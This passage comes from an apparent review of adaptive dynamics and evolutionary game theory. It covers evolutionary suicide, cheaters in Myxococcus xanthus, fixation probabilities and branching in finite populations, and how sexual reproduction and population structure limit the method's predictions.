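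Evolutionary suicide can happen without cheating. In a model by Gyllenberg and Parvinen that Geritz describes, small populations die out because individuals need others around them to reproduce. Larger populations can persist only if their trait lies within a certain range. That range contains no singular strategy where evolution could stop, so repeated replacement by slightly different mutants takes the population to the edge. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, Parvinen and Brännström (2016) found that suicide can also result when animals evolve to choose where to settle based on how many others are already there.

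Evolutionary suicide can also depend on another species. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* describes a predator that evolves a broader diet, which allows a competing consumer to invade. The invasion then shifts the community to a state in which the predator dies out. According to the article, evolutionary suicide appears in many ecological models, but experimenters have given it little attention.

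### Cheating in *Myxococcus xanthus*

The closest laboratory evidence comes from the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When its cells starve, tens of thousands of them gather into a fruiting body, and a small minority become spores. The cells coordinate this by exchanging chemical signals. Some mutants make too little signal to produce many spores on their own, but in a mixed group they use other cells' signals and form more than their share of the spores.

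The project page *MyxoEE-2* describes an experiment from 2001–2002 that Fiegna and Velicer published in 2003. They mixed each of three genetically distinct cheaters with the same cooperator, at 1% cheaters to 99% cooperators. In each of five cycles, the mixtures grew in nutrient-rich broth and then starved for five days on agar plates.

Cheaters can spread very fast under such conditions. In a separate test, *Mutation of rpoB Shifts the Nutrient Threshold Triggering Myxococcus Multicellular Development* reports that a cheater introduced at 1% formed about 25% of the viable spores after one round of starvation, a 33-fold rise in the ratio of cheaters to cooperators. If the ratio rose by the same factor in a second round, cheaters would make up about 92% of the population, leaving few cooperators to supply the signals.

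In the five-cycle experiment, some cheaters and cooperators coexisted for long periods because which type did better depended on how common each was. In other cases, cheating made the population crash, and the cheaters could die out while cooperators survived. That sequence resembles "the resident strikes back" more than evolutionary suicide. However, *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) cites *Myxococcus* experiments in which cheating led to large crashes and even extinctions.

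These experiments are good evidence that a cheater can invade and then ruin the population it depends on. They are much weaker evidence that evolutionary suicide can happen gradually, as it does in the model, because the researchers supplied cheaters that were already very different from the cooperators. Repeated starvation also made the population depend on cooperation at regular intervals, which may be harsher than conditions in soil.

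One cheater avoided this fate by evolving into a new cooperator, called Phoenix. It displaced the original cooperator, and its cheating ancestor could not exploit it. Later work traced the change to a mutation affecting a small RNA molecule that helps control when starving cells start to form fruiting bodies. An invasion test between the original cheater and cooperator could not have predicted this result, because Phoenix did not yet exist.

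## What does the test miss in finite populations, with large mutations or with sex?

The replacement theorem applies to very large populations, very small mutations and offspring that copy a single parent. In a finite population, whether a mutant takes over depends partly on chance. Its fixation probability is the chance that its descendants eventually make up the whole population. If a mutation has no effect and individuals do not differ in age, each of the N individuals in a population is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole future population, so the fixation probability is 1/N.

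### Taking over without being able to invade

Selection can work against a mutant while it is rare and still give it a better chance of taking over than a mutation with no effect. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, showed this for tit for tat in a population of unconditional defectors. At each step of their model, one individual has a single offspring, which takes the place of a randomly chosen individual. An individual with twice the fitness of another is twice as likely to be the parent. If f_i and g_i are the fitnesses of mutants and residents when there are i mutants, a single mutant's fixation probability is

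ρ = 1/(1 + Σ Π g_i/f_i),

where the product runs from i = 1 to k, and the sum from k = 1 to N − 1.

Suppose each encounter lasts ten rounds. In each round, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who exploits a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. In a population of ten, the average payoffs per encounter are:

| Number playing tit for tat | Payoff to tit for tat | Payoff to defectors |
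|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 12.2 |

In a population of 10, a lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the defectors, but two do better. If fitness is 0.9 plus a tenth of the payoff, the formula gives tit for tat a fixation probability of about 15%, compared with 10% for a neutral mutant. In a population of 5,000, tit for tat is at a disadvantage until it has nearly 300 players, and its fixation probability is about a hundredth of a neutral mutant's.

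Nowak and colleagues therefore call a strategy evolutionarily stable in a finite population only if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. Defection fails the second condition in the population of ten. Stability can also change with population size. In one of their examples, two strategies are both stable under ordinary theory, but only the first is stable in populations of up to 12, both are from 13 to 52, and only the second is from 53 upwards.

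When selection is weak and the population is large, selection favours replacement if mutants do better than residents when they make up a third of the population. This follows from expanding the formula, which weights the payoff difference at i mutants in proportion to N − i. The early stages therefore matter most, and the mutants' weighted average share is one third. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* (2018) points out that the order of the assumptions matters, because selection has to be weak even compared with 1/N. Tit for tat needs only about 6% of the population to gain the advantage, but in the population of 5,000 selection is too strong for the rule to apply. The article also suggests that no similar rule may hold when population size fluctuates.

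### When the infinite-population answer carries over

This problem can persist even when mutations are small and the population is large. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, proved that for any population size, one can construct a snowdrift game in which selection opposes the invasion of very similar mutants but favours their fixation. In their example, 200 individuals play in groups of five. A single mutant does slightly worse than the residents, but two or more mutants do better.

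The singular strategy in this example is a repeller, so gradual evolution would not take a population there. The second derivatives M and R show why. At a singular strategy, the difference in growth rate between mutants and residents is proportional to M − (M + R)p, where p is the mutants' share. The one-third rule uses the sign of this difference at p = 1/3, which is the sign of 2M − R. If M is negative, mutants cannot invade, but selection still favours their fixation if R is less than 2M. R is then also less than M, so the strategy is not convergence stable. Under the one-third rule, selection therefore does not favour the fixation of mutants when a strategy is both convergence stable and evolutionarily stable.

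The rule depends on the selection process, meaning how differences in fitness change the numbers of each type. Molina and Earn found a condition that guarantees stability under every selection process if the population is large enough. In our notation, M must be negative and R must be positive. A positive R means that the singular strategy can invade nearby residents. If R is negative, some selection processes favour fixation and others oppose it, however large the population. The stable game from the section on well-mixed populations meets the condition, with M = −1 and R = 7. So does every evolutionarily stable investment in a snowdrift game with diminishing returns.

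### Life history and the chance of fixation

Even the neutral benchmark of 1/N changes when individuals differ in age. Li, Kurokawa and colleagues (2016), in *How life history can sway the fixation probability of mutants*, studied a population with fixed numbers of young and old individuals, all of whom reproduce. The old then die, and some of the young survive to become the next old. If a fraction f of the population is young, a neutral mutation in one young individual has a fixation probability of

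1/[Nf(2 − f)].

In a population of 20, a neutral mutation that arises in a young individual has a 5% chance of fixation if all individuals are young and a 6.7% chance if half are. In the second case, a young individual has twice the reproductive value of an old one because it is certain to survive and reproduce again. Comparing the mutant's fixation probability with 1/20 would then make a neutral mutation look advantageous.

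In age-structured populations, a beneficial mutation that increases reproduction is least likely to fix when the fraction of young individuals is intermediate, whereas one that greatly improves survival is most likely to fix then. A survival advantage is useless if all the young survive anyway or if none do. Li and colleagues found that these effects persist in larger populations if selection is strong. However, their mutants have a constant advantage, so the results do not directly cover cooperation, where the advantage depends on how common the mutants are.

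A higher growth rate or lifetime output does not guarantee a better chance of fixation either. *Fixation probabilities depend on life history* (2008) models organisms that either die or produce a burst of offspring, and finds that mutations for larger bursts are the least likely to fix, because a lineage can die out before producing a burst. In *Population structure reverses selection of variants with proportionally scaled birth and death rates* (2025), a mutant that has 1% more offspring over its lifetime than the residents can have a fixation probability below 1/N if it also reproduces and dies much faster.

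### Chance can prevent a population from splitting

Wakano and Iwasa (2013), in *Evolutionary Branching in a Finite Population*, simulated the splitting game, in which a very large population evolves to an investment of 0.6 and then splits. With 8,000 individuals, the population split as soon as it reached 0.6. With 1,000, it stayed at 0.6 for a time that varied widely between runs before splitting, and with 200 it did not split.

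They explain this by following V, the variance of investment within the population. Near the singular strategy, V changes each generation by approximately

wV² − V/N + μσ².

The first term is the effect of selection, where w is M divided by the residents' fecundity, about 0.1 here. The second is the loss of variation through genetic drift, and the third is new variation from mutation, where μ is the mutation probability and σ² is the variance of the mutational steps. When V is small, selection is the weakest of the three because its effect depends on V². Drift can then hold the variance at a low level, unless

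4wμσ²N² > 1.

In these simulations, 1% of offspring were mutants and the typical mutational step was 0.02, so the threshold was about 800 individuals. A smaller population can split only if chance fluctuations make V large enough for selection to take over, and the average wait for a split grows exponentially as population size falls. The threshold is not sharp, since populations of 1,000 were often slow to split too.

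Adaptive dynamics assumes that mutational steps are tiny, but the smaller the steps, the larger the population must be for its predictions about branching to be reliable. Halving the steps doubles the population size needed. Chance can also determine what happens after branching. In simulations of 200 individuals in *Two-dimensional adaptive dynamics of evolutionary public goods games* (2021), only some of the runs that started out identical ended with two lasting types.

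Real populations also contain many similar types, rather than one resident and one mutant. In a game with two interchangeable public goods, adaptive dynamics predicts that a population is equally likely to split in any direction. But the simulated populations in *On the importance of evolving phenotype distributions on evolutionary diversification* (2021) usually split at right angles to the direction from which they had approached the branching point.

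### Chance can also keep several types

*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) studies the Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource. Two Hawks fight, a Dove gives way to a Hawk, and two Doves share. If the harm from a fight is twice the value of the resource, animals play Hawk half the time on average at equilibrium. The population could consist of equal numbers of Hawks and Doves, or of "mixers" that each play Hawk half the time. Payoffs are linear in the probability of playing Hawk, so M is zero and the invasion test cannot distinguish these possibilities.

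If Hawks, Doves and mixers start in equal numbers, the mixers take over only a little more than half the time, however large the population is, even though theorists had argued that chance should favour them in a large population. Otherwise the mixers disappear, and Hawks and Doves coexist for a time that grows exponentially with population size. New mutants will usually arrive long before either type is lost, so evolution no longer proceeds by one type completely replacing another.

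An established group of Hawks also changes selection on new strategies. Without one, if everyone plays Hawk too rarely, selection for playing it more often becomes stronger relative to drift as the population grows. With one, selection no longer strengthens in this way, and the other type's probability of playing Hawk can drift far from the equilibrium. Nunn and colleagues still expect mixers to dominate if only Hawks, Doves and mixers can arise. A single mixer's chance of replacing a mixture of Hawks and Doves is small and shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as a neutral mutant's does, but Hawks and Doves are far less likely to replace a population of mixers.

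### Why a local peak is not enough for large mutations

A negative M shows that a singular strategy is a local peak of invasion fitness, but there may be a higher point further away. The stable game has no higher point because its costs and benefits are quadratic, so in a population at the singular strategy, a mutant that invests y has an invasion fitness of exactly ½M(y − 0.6)², however large the mutation.

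A small change to the costs can alter this. Suppose that anyone who invests must also maintain cellular machinery at a fixed cost of 0.2. This cost is the same at every positive level of investment, so it does not affect the selection gradient or M, and investment still evolves to 0.6. A mutant that invests 0.5 loses 0.005, as before. But a mutation that disables the machinery reduces investment to zero. The mutant loses 0.18 from the lower investment but saves the fixed cost of 0.2, so it gains 0.02 overall and invades.

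A full pairwise invasibility plot would show this. The column for residents that invest 0.6 would have a plus at zero and minuses at all other mutant investments. If a column contains only minuses, no single mutant within the plotted range can invade, however large the mutation. The plot does not show how far a successful mutant spreads. In this example, non-investors make up only about 2% of the population when the two types reach equilibrium. Finding that number, and how the investors then evolve, requires a separate calculation with both types present.

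The plot is also limited to one trait. A memory-one strategy has four probabilities, so a search for mutants that can invade it, such as the unconditional defector that invades some reciprocators, has to cover a four-dimensional space.

### What sex changes

In most animals and many plants, individuals carry two copies of each gene and pass one to each offspring. While a mutant copy is rare, almost all its carriers also have a normal copy, so the invasion test compares these carriers with the residents. If one mutant copy slightly increases investment, the selection gradient still gives the direction of evolution.

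For some games, the clonal results hold much more generally. Van Cleve reviews proofs by Eshel, Feldman and others for behaviour that depends on two genes. Recombination shuffles the copies of these genes, but a new mutant copy of either gene still spreads only if its carriers have a higher average payoff than the residents. If a population resists every possible mutation, its average behaviour is an evolutionarily stable strategy in the original sense, whatever the rate of recombination. The available genes may prevent a population from reaching such a strategy in the short term, but later mutations can remove that obstacle.

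These proofs assume a large population, rare mutations, random pairs and a choice between two behaviours. They also assume that payoffs are linear in the probability of choosing each behaviour. M is then zero, so the proofs do not cover the nonlinear costs and benefits that cause branching.

Sex makes branching harder because parents of different types can have intermediate offspring. After the splitting game divides a clonal population, about 59% invest 1 and 41% invest 0. Now suppose the population reproduces sexually and a single gene controls investment. Two copies of one variant give an investment of 1, two copies of the other give 0, and one of each gives 0.5. If the variants had the same frequencies as the clonal types and mating were random, nearly half of all offspring would invest 0.5. In the clonal mixture, individuals that invest 0.5 get a payoff about 0.05 lower than either extreme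 type, but mating would produce new ones every generation.

If many genes each have a small effect, recombination produces intermediates that prevent the population from splitting into two distinct types. Two types can persist if a single gene determines the type and one of its variants fully masks the other, or if individuals prefer mates of their own type. Such preferences may evolve because they reduce the number of less successful intermediate offspring, but the clonal model does not show that they will.

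Recombination can also change the result when the evolving trait affects how genes are passed on. Van Cleve describes a model in which the environment switches between two states every 50 generations. Without recombination between the gene that controls the mutation rate and the gene it affects, the evolutionarily stable mutation rate is about 1 in 50. As recombination increases, this rate falls and then drops abruptly to zero.

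### The 2005 critique and the replies

Researchers were already debating many of these limits in 2005. Waxman and Gavrilets (2005) wrote *20 questions on adaptive dynamics* to explain the method to biologists who found its literature too technical, and to assess its strengths and weaknesses. They concluded that the method offers useful approximations but its conclusions hold only under certain restrictions.

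In *Pluralism in Evolutionary Theory*, Dieckmann and Doebeli (2005) saw the review as a clash between different ways of thinking about evolution. They attributed the clash to the complexity of a subject that ranges from DNA sequences to whole ecological communities. Meszéna (2005) defended the method in *Adaptive Dynamics: The Continuity Argument*. The replacement theorem also relies on continuity, since nearly identical types have nearly identical effects on their environment. Metz (2005) responded with *Eight Personal Rules for Doing Science*.

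Supporters and critics of adaptive dynamics disagreed especially about speciation. Supporters had presented branching as a way for one species to become two without geographical separation. Critics wanted the models examined more closely, because a split between clonal types does not explain why sexual individuals would stop interbreeding. This matters less for cooperation, since cooperators and defectors can belong to the same species, but the intermediate offspring they produce when they mate are still a problem.

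The continuity argument supports the selection gradient well, but it supports predictions about branching less well. The gradient vanishes near a singular strategy, leaving the much smaller effects of curvature, which drift and recombination can outweigh. Wakano and Iwasa's later results support the critics on this point, because a population of 200 is not unusually small. The results also show that the method works well for the same game in a population of 8,000.

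### Which limits matter more in structured populations

Finite population size matters most when a population is divided into groups or neighbourhoods, because these can be very small even when the total population is large. *Delayed evolutionary branching in small populations* (Claessen, Andersson and colleagues, 2007) discusses work in which random variation in local numbers favours more dispersal than a deterministic model predicts. Small groups contain relatives that compete with each other, which the island model includes through relatedness. A disperser may also find a less crowded place, which the island model leaves out because its group size is fixed. On networks where some individuals have more neighbours than others, a cooperator's fixation probability also depends on where it first appears (*Public goods games on any population structure*, 2026).

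Local interaction usually makes M smaller, which makes predictions of branching especially fragile. In the splitting game in groups of two, M falls from 0.4 to about 0.15 if 70% of adults are immigrants. Using Wakano and Iwasa's formula as a rough guide, we estimate that the population size needed for prompt branching rises from about 800 to 1,300.

In age-structured populations, drift is a problem mainly because the predicted advantages can be so small. In John and Müller's model, cooperators have an advantage of 0.00025 per year, or 0.5% per 20-year generation, which drift would largely hide in a population of a few hundred. Invasion by large mutations is also harder to rule out, because a schedule of investment by age has too many dimensions for an invasibility plot.

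Sex matters most when help goes to relatives. In the clonal model of adults that protect the juveniles around them, all of a mutant's offspring carry its mutation. In a sexual population, a rare mutant usually mates with a resident, and only half of their offspring inherit the mutation. A mutant that protects its own young gives half its protection to juveniles without the mutation, so we cannot apply the clonal thresholds for the evolution of care directly to sexual animals.
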